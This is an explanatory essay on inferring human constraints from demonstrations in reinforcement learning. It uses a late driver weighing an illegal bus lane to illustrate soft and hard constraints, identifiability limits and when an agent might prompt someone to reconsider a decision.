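# Learned human constraints: whether they match what people endorse, and when an agent should ask people to reconsider

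## What are learned human constraints, and what is it to endorse one?

A learned human constraint is a rule, or a penalty for breaking a rule, that a computer program infers from records of what people do. Researchers study such constraints because people follow many rules that nobody has written down for a machine, and break even the written ones when enough is at stake. To endorse a constraint is to accept that it should govern the decision. People sometimes break constraints they endorse and follow others that they don't.

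A driver is late for a nine o'clock meeting and stuck in standing traffic. Using the empty bus lane beside her would save six minutes. The United Kingdom has a public rule for this case. Under Rule 141 of the Highway Code, in the chapter *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, drivers should not use a bus lane during its period of operation unless signs allow it. This lane is in operation, and she can either stay in the queue or pull across.

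### Objectives, constraints and demonstrations

Leaving the rules aside, the driver's objective is to arrive quickly. Researchers also call this the nominal reward, meaning what an agent (a person or a program that makes decisions) would pursue if no constraint applied. A hard constraint is a limit the agent may never cross. A soft constraint is a limit it may cross, but with a penalty that researchers express as a number. Suppose the penalty for using the bus lane is equivalent to ten minutes of delay. The driver will then use the lane to save fifteen minutes but not to save six. In an emergency each minute is worth more, so a smaller saving can outweigh the penalty. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) begins with a similar choice, whether to break the speed limit in an emergency.

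A soft constraint is different from a hard one with exceptions. Rule 145 of the Highway Code forbids driving on the pavement except to gain lawful access to property or in an emergency. Being late is not one of those exceptions, however late the driver is. If the rule were a soft constraint, with a finite penalty for driving on the pavement, a large enough gain would always outweigh the penalty.

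Constraints also differ in what they attach to. *Making Human-Like Moral Decisions* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with driving under time pressure. Some constraints attach to an action, such as driving the wrong way, some to a place or situation, such as being on the sidewalk, and others to a feature that many situations share, such as a lane being reserved for public transport. A program that has learned a penalty for that feature on one road can apply the penalty on a road it has no records of.

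A policy specifies which action to take in every situation, or how probable each action should be. A driver who cares only about arriving has a different policy from one who also cares about staying out of bus lanes. An observer cannot see the policy, only demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of situations and actions, such as a log of where the car was and what the driver did next. In constraint inference (also called inverse constrained reinforcement learning), a program takes the demonstrations and a stated objective and searches for the constraints that best explain why people did not simply take the quickest way. These are the learned constraints.

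Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) write in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* that constraints typically arise from morals, norms or rules and often go unstated, so a program has to infer them from how others act. The alternative is for a designer to write the norms in by hand, which takes expert knowledge of both the domain and the rules. But linking learned constraints to morals requires an assumption about why people acted as they did, since a log of a car's position, for example, doesn't record why the driver kept out of a lane.

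Drivers also keep out of bus lanes, or enter them, for reasons unrelated to whether they accept the rule. In *More than a third of drivers admit to accidentally driving in a bus lane*, a survey by the British motoring organisation RAC, 36% of drivers said they had driven in a bus lane by accident and only 4% admitted doing so deliberately. Another 28% said they never drive in bus lanes, even when the lanes are open to them, to avoid any risk of a fine. Drivers were reporting their own offences, so the 4% is probably low, and RAC campaigns for warning letters in place of first fines, so it has an interest in showing that the offences are accidental. Still, a log of drivers' behaviour around bus lanes will include some who accept the rule but enter because they misread the sign, and some who keep out only to avoid a fine.

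### What one driver does, says and would accept

Four things can differ from one another in the late driver's case: what she does, what most drivers on her road do, what she says is right, and what she would accept after thinking it over.

Suppose a driver takes a lane that the rules forbid her to use. A log of her journeys records that she took it, but not what most drivers do or what she thinks of the rule. Logs from many cars would show what most drivers do, and might show that nearly all of them wait in the queue. If a colleague asks her about it, she may say that using the lane is wrong but she did it because she was late. People do break rules they believe in. Or she may say that the rule is pointless when the lane is empty. Researchers can collect judgements like these as well as records of conduct. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules* (2022), for example, draws on empirical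 data about moral judgement.

Her answer may not be her considered view, though. She may be telling her colleague what he wants to hear, or she may never have thought about it. If she then learned that cars leaving the lane at the next junction regularly hold up a full bus, she might stop believing that the rule is pointless. Reflection can also weaken a constraint. A driver who has always kept out of every bus lane may learn that one of them carries only one bus an hour, and decide that breaking the rule there deserves a much smaller penalty than she had been giving it.

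A person endorses a constraint when she accepts it as one that should govern the decision, whether or not she acts in line with it. Reflective endorsement is endorsement that survives informed and careful reconsideration, and philosophers disagree about what that has to involve. In either sense, people endorse a constraint at a certain strength. Two drivers may both accept the rule against driving in the bus lane, one as a hard constraint and the other as a soft one that saving more than ten minutes would outweigh. They will behave identically on most mornings, but differently on a day when the lane would save each of them twelve minutes. A program that had learned only that both drivers respect bus lanes would be wrong about one of them.

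### Descriptive and injunctive norms

In social psychology, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) define a descriptive norm as what most others do and an injunctive norm as what most others approve or disapprove of (*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*). Descriptive norms influence people by providing evidence. For example, if everyone turns off at the same junction, the road ahead is probably blocked. Injunctive norms influence people through the rewards and punishments that others hand out. They argue that the two are easy to confuse because what people approve of is often also what they do.

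Their first experiment took place where the norms conflicted. In the parking garage of a university-affiliated hospital, the researchers tucked a large handbill under the windshield wiper of each car and watched from hiding as 139 visitors returned to their cars. There were no bins, so drivers could either take the handbill with them or drop it. The researchers littered the floor for some two-hour blocks and cleaned it for others. When the floor was littered, 41% of drivers dropped the handbill, compared with 11% when it was clean. The gap widened to 54% versus 6% when an accomplice had just drawn attention to the floor by dropping a handbill.

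Disapproval of littering was strong and widespread in society, according to earlier work that Cialdini and colleagues cite, and it did not change with the state of the garage floor. A program that learned from the littered garage would still infer a much weaker constraint against littering than one that learned from the clean garage, and neither program would have measured what the drivers approved of.

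The distinction matters for what an agent tells people as well as for what it learns from them. In *Managing social norms for persuasive impact* (2006), Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues put up signs beside paths in Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where visitors were taking fossil wood, and counted how many marked pieces disappeared. Visitors took 7.92% of the pieces when the sign said that many past visitors had removed wood, and 1.67% when it asked them not to remove any. The experiment had no condition without a sign, so it cannot show whether any of the messages raised theft above its usual level. But the results suggest that telling the late driver "most drivers use this lane at this hour" would be a bad way to keep them out of it.

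An injunctive norm is a fact about a group, so it is still not the same as a person's endorsement. The driver may know that others disapprove of what she is doing but think they are mistaken.

### Copying a decision and questioning it

Glazier and colleagues propose two uses for an agent that has learned how people trade rules against goals. The agent could "mirror human behavior", or it could draw people's attention to situations where they could make better decisions. In their 2022 follow-up, they write "and/or" instead of "or", which allows one agent to do both. Loreggia and colleagues describe the second use in moral terms. They want machines to alert people when a program predicts that those people will probably do something unethical, and they treat accurate prediction as the first step.

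Both uses assume, as Glazier and colleagues write, that people deciding under constraints often rely on heuristics and approximations that are subject to bias and noise. A program that computes the best possible trade-off will therefore not act as people do, so the researchers use a psychological model of choice that can reproduce departures from rationality. A faithful copy of human behavior includes those departures, but an agent that alerts people to them needs some way to tell a lapse from a decision the person would stand by.

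The late driver shows how these tasks differ. Over one winter, a program records that she takes the bus lane whenever it saves her six minutes or more, and it infers a penalty of somewhat less than six minutes. A copying agent driving her car would take the lane too, which would be correct for a copy. An alerting agent with the same learned constraint would compare the six minutes saved with the penalty, find that the saving is larger, and have no reason to send an alert. If anything, it would query the one morning she stayed in the queue. Yet on reflection she might put the penalty at ten minutes and regard her use of the lane that winter as a bad habit.

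An agent that copies her behaviour treats it as the standard. To alert her when her behaviour falls short, the agent needs a different standard, because a penalty fitted to a habit cannot show that the habit is wrong.

A constraint learned from a driver's own behavior can catch a slip. If she nearly always waits but one morning swerves into the lane in a temper, the program can detect the departure from her usual pattern, and she may be glad to be asked about it. Judging her habits requires a standard from outside her own driving. Researchers could fit the constraint to everyone on her road, but that would make the descriptive norm the standard, with the same problems as in the littered garage. Fitting it to drivers with clean records might work rather well, but the standard would then come from whoever chose those drivers, and the program would fill in the detail.

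Researchers can also write the constraints themselves. Loreggia and colleagues define a decision environment that already contains the constraints, and build an agent to predict how people will weigh them against reaching the goal. An "unethical move" in that environment is one that breaks a constraint the researchers chose. In 2021 experiments by Glazier and colleagues, a program inferred constraints from demonstrations, but the researchers had already placed those constraints in a simulated grid, and the demonstrations came from a simulated agent. Experiments with human decision makers were planned but had not yet been run. The simulated experiments could test whether the program recovered the right constraint, but they included no people who could endorse or reject it.

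An alerting agent, then, can use a learned constraint to forecast that the driver is about to pull across, or to judge whether pulling across would be a mistake. For the forecast, the constraint only has to fit her behaviour. A program could make excellent forecasts and still have no basis for judging whether she is making a mistake.

A reconsideration prompt is a mild alert that asks a person to look again at a decision but leaves the choice to her. For example, an agent might ask a driver, "This lane is for buses until ten. Do you still want to use it?" Such a prompt reduces the difficulty but doesn't remove it, because it still implies that there is something to reconsider and takes her attention while she is driving. Rule 150 of the Highway Code covers the danger of distraction from in-vehicle systems. An agent therefore needs a reason to ask, even when it can't refuse her choice.

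Can we judge people's behavior by a constraint learned from that behavior? If we can, even only some of the time, when should an agent use the constraint to question a person's decision?

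## How does a program infer a constraint from behaviour?

A program infers a constraint by comparing what people did with what it would expect them to do if no constraint applied. The comparison requires a model of the road, a stated objective and an assumption about how closely people pursue that objective.

### Markov decision processes, costs and budgets

Researchers usually model the decision as a Markov decision process. The model specifies the states an agent can be in (such as positions on a road), the actions it can take in each state, the probability that an action leads to each possible next state, and the reward for each transition. The transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. The model also includes the probability of starting in each state and a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Each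 demonstration records one path through the model, called a trajectory.

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function and a budget. The cost function gives each transition a cost, separate from its reward, and the budget limits the total cost. Glazier and colleagues note that a budget of zero amounts to a hard constraint, because the agent may never make a transition that has a cost. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with a larger budget may exceed it on some trajectories, provided that its expected cost stays within the budget. If each bus-lane trip costs 1 and the late driver has a budget of 0.2 per trip, she can use the lane on one trip in five.

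A budget on how often she uses the lane is closely related to a penalty for each use. To solve the constrained problem, researchers often multiply the cost by a number (the Lagrange multiplier) and subtract the result from the reward. They choose the number so that the agent just stays within its budget. The multiplier then works like the penalty in a soft constraint.

### Inferring hard constraints

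*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) sets out a method that much of the later work builds on. The program starts with a nominal model, which includes the objective but not the constraints. For example, a general model of cars might allow speeds of up to 500 km/h on a road where the limit is 100 km/h. The program then looks for the constraints that, when added to this model, make the demonstrations most probable.

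To say how probable a demonstration is, the program has to assume something about the demonstrator. Scobee and Sastry use the maximum-entropy model, in which the probability of a trajectory grows exponentially with its reward:

probability of a trajectory = exp(reward) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(reward) over every trajectory that the model allows, so the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the late driver loses one unit of reward for every three minutes of travel. The bus lane takes six minutes, for a reward of −2, and the ordinary lane takes twelve, for a reward of −4. With no constraint, she takes the bus lane on exp(−2) / (exp(−2) + exp(−4)) = 0.1353 / (0.1353 + 0.0183), or 88.1%, of her trips. She takes the ordinary lane on the other 11.9% because the model treats people as imperfect optimisers.

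Suppose a log shows her in the ordinary lane on all 100 trips. The unconstrained model gives each of those trips a probability of 11.9%. If the program forbids the bus lane, only one route remains, so each trip has a probability of 100%. This changes Z but not the rewards of her trips. The best constraint is therefore the one that rules out the trajectories with the most total probability under the model, without ruling out any that the demonstrator took.

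Without a limit on the search, the program would forbid everything not in the log. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by considering only simple constraints, each of which forbids one state, one action or one feature. The program adds the constraint that removes the most probability, recalculates, and repeats until another constraint would barely bring the model closer to the demonstrations. The resulting set isn't always the best of its size, but it removes at least 63% of the probability that the best set would.

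In a simulated nine-by-nine grid with 100 demonstrations, the program found constraints on states, actions and features. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because that move was so unlikely on the way to the goal that its absence from the demonstrations was only weak evidence of a ban.

Scobee and Sastry also used data from people. Sixteen volunteers walked across a floor with an obstacle in the middle. The program had learned the objective from walks over the empty floor, so it could attribute any difference to something new. A city could make the same comparison with driving logs from before and after it painted a bus lane. In the experiment, the program correctly inferred an obstacle in the centre, along with three constraints that weren't there. People walk round an obstacle whether or not they approve of it, so the experiment could not test whether they endorsed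 the constraint.

The program can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. If the driver uses the bus lane once in 100 trips, a model that forbids the lane gives that trip a probability of zero, so the program has to drop the constraint and go back to predicting that she will use the lane 88% of the time. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge the problem and suggest relaxing this requirement in future work.

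### Inferring soft constraints

Glazier and colleagues relaxed it in 2021 with a method called MESC-IRL, short for Max Entropy Inverse Soft Constraint IRL. (IRL is inverse reinforcement learning, the wider practice of inferring rewards from behaviour.) Instead of forbidding the bus lane, the program charges for it:

constrained reward = nominal reward − learned penalty

The program attaches penalties to features. In the researchers' grids, each square, direction of movement and colour is one of 92 features. The penalty for a step is the sum of its features' penalties.

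A trajectory's probability still grows exponentially with its reward, which is now the constrained reward. MESC-IRL also multiplies in the probability that each action had the outcome it did, so it can handle worlds where actions sometimes go wrong. The program then adjusts the penalties to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. The gradient, which gives the direction of each adjustment, is a simple difference:

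gradient for a penalty = how often the model expects the feature − how often the demonstrations contain it

If the model visits the bus lane more often than the driver does, the gradient is positive and the penalty rises. If it visits less often, the penalty falls. The program stops when the model and the driver visit the lane equally often.

Say the log now shows the driver in the bus lane on 20 of 100 trips. With no penalty, the model expects her there on 88.1% of trips, so the gradient is 0.881 − 0.2 = 0.681 and the penalty rises. At a penalty of 2 the routes are equally attractive and the model expects 50%, which is still too many. The stopping point is easy to calculate. With a penalty of p, the bus lane has a reward of −2 − p and the ordinary lane still has −4, so the model's log odds of choosing the bus lane are the difference, 2 − p. The driver's own log odds are ln(0.2/0.8), or about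 −1.39. Setting the two equal gives

p = 2 − ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ 3.39

or about ten minutes of delay. This is also the multiplier for a driver with a budget of 0.2, so the budget and the penalty describe the same behaviour.

The table shows what each method would make of other logs from the same road.

| Bus-lane trips out of 100 | Does the hard-constraint method forbid the lane? | Penalty under MESC-IRL |
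|---|---|---|
| 50 | No | 2.00 |
| 20 | No | 3.39 |
| 5 | No | 4.94 |
| 1 | No | 6.60 |
| 0 | Yes | No finite value |

In the last row, a larger penalty always makes the log more probable, so the penalty keeps growing until the program stops adjusting it. A soft constraint approaches a hard one as its penalty grows.

The penalty of 3.39 is larger than the 2 units that the bus lane saves, so under the model the ordinary lane was the better choice for her on every trip, and the 20 bus-lane trips were random departures. They may have been lapses, or she may have been rushing someone to hospital each time and would never have entered the lane otherwise. The penalty is 3.39 either way, because the log records only which route she took. A program could separate the two cases if the log marked emergencies as a feature, but someone would have to decide beforehand to record them.

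The ten-minute estimate also depends on the model's assumption about how erratic she is. If one unit of reward were one minute instead of three, the model would describe a more consistent driver, and the same 20 trips would give a penalty of about 7.4 minutes.

Whether the program has learned a penalty or a hard constraint matters when it applies the result elsewhere. Suppose that on another road the bus lane still takes six minutes but the ordinary lane takes 24, for a reward of −8. With a penalty of 3.39, the model predicts that the driver will use the bus lane on 93% of trips. With a hard constraint, it predicts that she will stay in the ordinary lane however long the trip takes. Liu and colleagues show the same difference with their own two-route example.

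### From penalties to probabilities

Glazier and colleagues also wanted to compare their penalties with hard constraints, and to compare environments that measure reward on different scales. They therefore convert each penalty into a number between 0 and 1, which they treat as the probability that a constraint applies:

probability = sigmoid((penalty − σ) / σ)

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. σ, a pooled standard deviation, measures how widely rewards vary in the nominal and learned models. A penalty equal to σ gives a probability of 0.5, and larger penalties give higher probabilities. A penalty of zero still gives 0.27.

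If each of the driver's routes counts as a single step, σ is 0.86 and her penalty of 3.39 gives a probability of 0.95. Glazier and colleagues counted any probability of 0.6 or more as a constraint in their comparison with hard constraints. By that standard, the program would report that the bus lane is closed to her, although she used it on a fifth of her trips. The conversion measures how large a penalty is relative to the other rewards, so it's a poor guide to whether she regards the lane as off limits.

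### The gridworld tests

Glazier and colleagues tested MESC-IRL in nine-by-nine grids like those of Scobee and Sastry. Each step reduced the agent's reward by 4, or about 5.7 on a diagonal, and reaching the goal added 10. To test soft constraints, they generated random grids with the start and the goal at least eight moves apart, coloured six squares blue and six green, and placed constraints on six squares. Every constraint carried a penalty that reduced the reward by 50. Actions failed 10% of the time, and the agent then moved at random. The researchers generated 10 sets of 100 demonstrations and gave them to the program.

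They then counted two kinds of error. A false positive is a constraint that doesn't exist in the true world but whose probability the program overestimates by more than a chosen threshold. A false negative is a real constraint whose probability the program underestimates by more than the threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, the program almost never added constraints that weren't there and rarely underestimated real ones. Both kinds of error fell sharply with more demonstrations. In a separate test on hard constraints, MESC-IRL produced fewer false positives than Scobee and Sastry's method when demonstrations were scarce, and performed about equally well when there were more.

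In the 2022 version of their work, Glazier and colleagues reported only false positives. They argued that false negatives can mislead, because no program could learn about a blocked corner of the grid that no reasonable path goes near. That is fair when judging the algorithm, but a missed constraint is still a failure for an agent that is supposed to alert people. Such an agent would give no warning the first time a driver headed for a forbidden lane that nobody in the log had any reason to use.

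The 2022 version also tested whether penalties carry over to a new grid. The researchers moved the start, the goal, the colours and the constrained squares, and supplied 50 new demonstrations. Across 50 random grids, agents that began with penalties from an earlier grid learned faster and earned more reward than agents that started from scratch.

We can learn little from these results about the strength of a constraint. A penalty of 50 outweighs twelve ordinary steps, so in a grid of this size it was nearly always better to go round a constrained square than to cross it. Every penalty was also the same, so the tests could not show whether the program can tell a strong constraint from a weak one.

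No human supplied the demonstrations, and the researchers set the constraints. In the tests of how an agent combines goals with constraints, Glazier and colleagues specify that the demonstrator followed the optimal policy for the constrained world. An optimal agent crosses a constrained square only when crossing is worth the penalty or when an action fails. The program's model included the failure rate, so it could discount accidental crossings. A log of real driving also contains accidental violations, such as those caused by misread signs, but nobody can give the program their rate.

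### What newer methods can do

The field has grown quickly since these two early methods. A survey by Liu and colleagues compares 18 methods, of which 14 can handle continuous states, such as a car's exact position and speed, and 13 can handle worlds where actions have uncertain results. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adapted Scobee and Sastry's likelihood to continuous states. It replaced the list of forbidden items with a neural network that estimates the probability that a given action is permissible in a given state.

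Some of the newer methods would help with the late driver. When demonstrations are few, Bayesian methods produce a probability distribution over possible constraints instead of a single answer. Another method lets the user set a confidence level, then returns a constraint that is, with that confidence, at least as strict as the true one. Researchers can also use this method to tell when they have enough demonstrations. A third method takes a log from several kinds of demonstrator, sorts the trajectories into groups and infers a separate constraint for each group. It could separate drivers who never enter the bus lane from those who sometimes do. But it sorts drivers by what they did, so it would group a driver who accepts the rule with one who is only afraid of a fine.

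According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2022), most methods assume that the objective is known and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data. Other methods infer the objective and the constraints together, but Liu and colleagues warn that this makes the true constraints much harder to identify.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still uses the maximum-entropy model, which assumes the most random behaviour that matches how often each feature appears in the demonstrations. The model's gradient is the same as MESC-IRL's with the sign reversed, because it adjusts rewards instead of penalties.

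Other researchers no longer try to recover the constraint. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, object to methods that score a whole trajectory by multiplying the probabilities that each step is safe. A trajectory of 20 steps that are each 90% likely to be safe then scores only 12%, and the agent becomes too cautious. Their method, SafeQIL, scores each action by the reward and safety it is expected to lead to, so an agent that has reached a state that may be unsafe can still try to return to safer ones.

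SafeQIL estimates whether a state is safe from how likely it is to belong among the demonstrated states. This would work badly for the late driver, because 20 trips in the log would count as evidence that the bus lane is safe. The method also produces a policy but no list of constraints, so she would have no stated rule to inspect and accept or reject.

Most demonstrations do not currently come from people. Researchers call the demonstrator an "expert", but the expert can be a program, and Papadopoulos and Vouros define demonstrations as samples from an "expert policy". Liu and colleagues report that most test beds are simulated. Researchers typically add an obstacle to a grid or a speed limit to a simulated robot, then check whether the learning program can infer that constraint.

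The survey's main example of a more realistic test is a driving benchmark that uses recorded traffic from German highways. The program controls one car among the recorded vehicles, and the benchmark tests two constraints, a top speed of 40 metres per second and a gap of at least 20 metres to other cars. Liu and colleagues don't specify whether a person or a program produced the demonstrations for the controlled car, though human drivers produced the traffic around it. The recordings cover only the road, the vehicles and their trajectories, so a program could learn from them what gap drivers keep but not what gap they think they should keep.

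## Does matching behaviour show which constraint a person holds?

Matching behaviour does not show which constraint a person holds, because different combinations of goals, constraints, beliefs and errors can produce the same behaviour. A quantity is identifiable if different values of it would produce different data. The late driver's penalty is identifiable only given facts or assumptions about what she notices, what she believes and how she makes mistakes.

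### Two drivers with the same log

A penalty of 3.39 explains why a driver uses the bus lane on 20% of her trips, provided that she considers both lanes every time. A driver with no penalty could also use the lane on 20% of her trips if she rarely notices it because her mind is on the meeting. The model predicts that anyone without a penalty takes the lane 88.1% of the time when they notice it, so she would use it on 20% of her trips if she noticed it on 22.7% of them (0.227 × 0.881 = 0.2).

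Any log from this road has the same probability under both accounts. A thousand more trips would give a more precise estimate of the 20% but no evidence for one account over the other. A program built on either account would copy the driver equally well.

The predictions differ when road conditions change. Suppose roadworks lengthen the trip in the ordinary lane from 12 minutes to 36, which lowers its reward from −4 to −12. The table shows each driver's use of the bus lane before and during the roadworks, and adds two drivers whose behaviour also matches the original log.

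| Driver | Normal traffic | Roadworks |
|---|---|---|
| Always notices the lane, penalty of 3.39 | 20% | 99.9% |
| Notices it on half her trips, penalty of 2.41 | 20% | 50% |
| Notices it on 22.7% of her trips, no penalty | 20% | 23% |
| Always notices it, no penalty, but wrongly believes it takes 16 minutes | 20% | 99.9% |

Ten trips during the roadworks would be enough to tell a penalty of 3.39 from inattention. The probability of taking the bus lane on all ten is about 99% for the driver with the penalty and less than one in a million for the inattentive driver.

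This test assumes that the inattentive driver's attention stays the same. A driver who has been stuck for half an hour probably looks harder for a way out, and if she looks hard enough, she too will use the lane nearly every time. The test also can't distinguish the driver with the penalty from the one with the false belief. That would require telling a driver how long the bus lane really takes and seeing whether she starts using it.

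The program wrongly assumes that the inattentive driver chose between two lanes, when she usually saw only one. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study errors of this kind in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. The mistake would matter for a reconsideration prompt. A driver with a penalty already gives the rule some weight, so a reminder might help her when she is careless. The inattentive driver gives the rule no weight, and under the model, a prompt that drew her attention to the lane on every trip would raise her use of it from 20% to 88%.

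### Why observation alone cannot settle it

Changing the road can't rule out every alternative. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns what she wants into actions and includes all her biases. A program can observe only the policy that the two produce together. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, since a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. So unless the program assumes something about the planner, even a complete record of behaviour can't rule out any reward function.

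This is a "no free lunch" result, the name for theorems showing that a method can't succeed on every problem without assumptions. The usual way round such results is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation, and they argue that this doesn't help. Any explanation of the driver's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce her policy. A few extra lines of code can turn that policy into an absurd explanation, so some absurd explanations are about as short as the shortest explanation possible. Three of them are:

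- She wants nothing, and this is simply how she drives.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, so she never makes a mistake.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does at each moment, so every choice is a mistake.

One can also reverse both the reward and the planner in a sensible explanation. The resulting driver wants to be late and to break the bus-lane rule, but reliably fails at both. She behaves like the sensible driver on every road, including during the roadworks, and describing her takes hardly any more code.

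The driver's behaviour fits both of these explanations, but they have different implications for what an alerting agent should do. The agent never has a reason to question her if she wants exactly what she does, but it should question everything she does if she wants the opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the program knows the person's policy and environment perfectly, so more data wouldn't solve the problem. Their argument about simplicity also depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, one in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Without that condition, someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Their further claim that sensible explanations are longer than the absurd ones is a conjecture. They support it by arguing that a sensible explanation has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, and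 that people disagree about what counts as irrational.

Most people would agree that the driver doesn't want to be late. People often agree about one another's motives, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer that they must share "normative assumptions", which go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. Constraint inference also relies on such assumptions, because researchers specify the objective and assume that people pursue it with random errors. The theorem shows that the figure of 3.39 depends on assumptions that the driver's behaviour can't confirm, but not that the figure is wrong. In practice, an inattentive driver is a bigger concern than one who wants to be late, because inattentive drivers are common.

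### How wrong can the model of the driver be?

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) analyse how much damage it does when a program makes a wrong assumption about how people make decisions. They cover three standard models and use two tests of whether the learned reward is close enough to the true one. The weaker test requires both rewards to have the same best policies, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

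The optimality model assumes that people always choose a best action, and it fails both tests if that assumption is wrong in any way. The Boltzmann-rational model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely, passes the weaker test if the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often. It still passes the stricter test if it is wrong about how consistent the person is, but not if it is wrong about anything else. The same is true of the maximum causal entropy model, which is closely related to the model in MESC-IRL.

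The driver who notices the lane on 22.7% of her trips fails even the weaker condition. The bus lane is the better route by her own standards, but she usually takes the other one, so the program infers the opposite preference. If she noticed the lane on 60% of her trips, she would use it on 53% of all her trips and meet the condition. The program would then correctly infer that she prefers the bus lane on this road, but it would also infer a penalty of 1.89, or nearly six minutes, that she doesn't have. On a road where the lane saved only three minutes, it would wrongly predict that she prefers the queue.

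Even an error about a driver's consistency can lead to a mistake about which route is better for her on another road. Constraint inference holds the reward for travel time fixed, so the error distorts the estimated penalty. In the earlier example, a different assumption about the driver's consistency changed her penalty from about ten minutes to 7.4. Under either penalty, she does better to avoid the lane when it saves six minutes, but when it saves nine, she does better to take it under the 7.4-minute penalty and avoid it under the ten-minute one.

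Skalse and Abate also show that all three models can fail the weaker test if the program is wrong about the transition probabilities or the discount factor. Suppose a fine for using the lane arrives a month later and the driver cares little about next month. A program that assumes she is more patient will conclude that she hardly minds fines. Even with the right model, a learned reward may give the wrong best policies in a world with different transition probabilities.

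These results assume a finite number of states and actions and unlimited data. They also treat two rewards as either equivalent or not. Skalse and Abate expect small errors in the discount factor or transition probabilities to produce similar best policies, but they leave the analysis to later work. They add that the results about such errors may not hold when a program is limited to a narrow range of rewards. Constraint inference usually has this limit because it fixes the objective and learns only the constraints, so the results are a reason for caution but don't prove that it fails.

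### A forbidden state or a point of no return?

Even when the driver follows the rules perfectly and the program models her correctly, the program may still learn the set of states from which breaking a rule is unavoidable instead of the states that break it, as Qadri, Swamy and colleagues show in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025).

Suppose a road ends in a bus-only gate, with no turning before it, and a rule forbids cars from driving through the gate. A car that is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If it is still at that speed 20 metres from the gate, it will go through whatever the driver does. A driver who always obeys the rule is therefore never that close at that speed, and her log would look the same if the rule also forbade being that close at that speed.

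The backward reachable tube is the engineering term for the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, including failure itself. Qadri and colleagues count failure as unavoidable if the driver can't guarantee avoiding it under the worst disturbances, such as wind or a slippery surface. They prove that avoiding the failure and avoiding the tube lead to the same best policies, so an observer can't tell from demonstrations which of the two the demonstrator was trying to avoid.

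They also prove that constraint inference recovers exactly the tube under ideal conditions, namely a perfect solver, a demonstrator who never breaks the rule, and demonstrations that cover every state outside the tube. The inference program compares the states that an unconstrained agent visits with those that the demonstrator visits, and forbids the ones that only the unconstrained agent reaches.

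The tube depends on the demonstrator's dynamics, meaning how the vehicle responds to its controls. A lorry that brakes half as hard as the car needs 50 metres to stop, so its tube begins further from the gate even though the rule is the same.

Qadri and colleagues tested this with two simulated cars and a circular obstacle. One car had about twice as much control over its speed and turning as the other. For each car, they gave the program roughly 200 demonstrations generated by another program. The learned constraints resembled the tubes that a separate solver computed, and the less agile car had the larger one. An agile vehicle can turn away at the last moment, so its tube is almost the same as the obstacle. Researchers in this field commonly use agile vehicles, which makes the difference between tube and obstacle easy to miss.

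A constraint learned from lorries would be too cautious for cars. An alerting agent that used it might question a car driver 40 metres from the gate, even though she could still stop comfortably and no rule prohibited her from being there. If the agent instead used a constraint learned from cars, it would prompt a lorry driver too late.

Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints on features that don't depend on the vehicle, such as whether a stretch of road is reserved for buses. They also suggest collecting demonstrations from vehicles with different dynamics and keeping only the states that every learned constraint forbids. They leave both ideas to future work.

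### What better demonstrations can settle

Varying the task helps a program tell what is forbidden from what the demonstrator merely had no reason to do. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a maze whose walls a simulated robot could pass through for a penalty. The demonstrators, which were also programs, avoided the walls on ten tasks with different starting points and goals. Given demonstrations of only one task, the learning program inferred extra walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a constraint from each task separately and then combining the ten also failed. Learning one constraint from all ten tasks together approximately recovered the real walls.

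The method requires the objective of each task, and the constraint and dynamics must be the same in every task. To guarantee finding the exact constraint, Kim and colleagues' condition requires far more: as many distinct, optimal demonstrators as there are pairs of states and actions, with no demonstrator's pattern of visits being a mixture of the others'. A grid of 100 squares with four moves would require 400 demonstrators. They consider finding the exact constraint too strict a goal. They show that, given enough tasks of the kind it will face later, an agent can learn to act about as safely as the demonstrators on average without identifying the constraint everywhere.

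Matching people's behaviour may be good enough for an agent that acts on its own, but an agent that questions people needs the constraint to be right wherever those people go. In a separate experiment with one task, Kim and colleagues added random errors to the demonstrators' actions. The learned policy was still safe, but the program no longer recovered the exact constraint.

For the late driver, varying the task could mean recording trips on which the bus lane saves different amounts of time. These trips would distinguish a penalty from a constant rate of inattention, as the roadworks did. But more tasks wouldn't distinguish the gate from the approach to it. Qadri and colleagues point out that their result holds even with many tasks if those tasks share the same dynamics.

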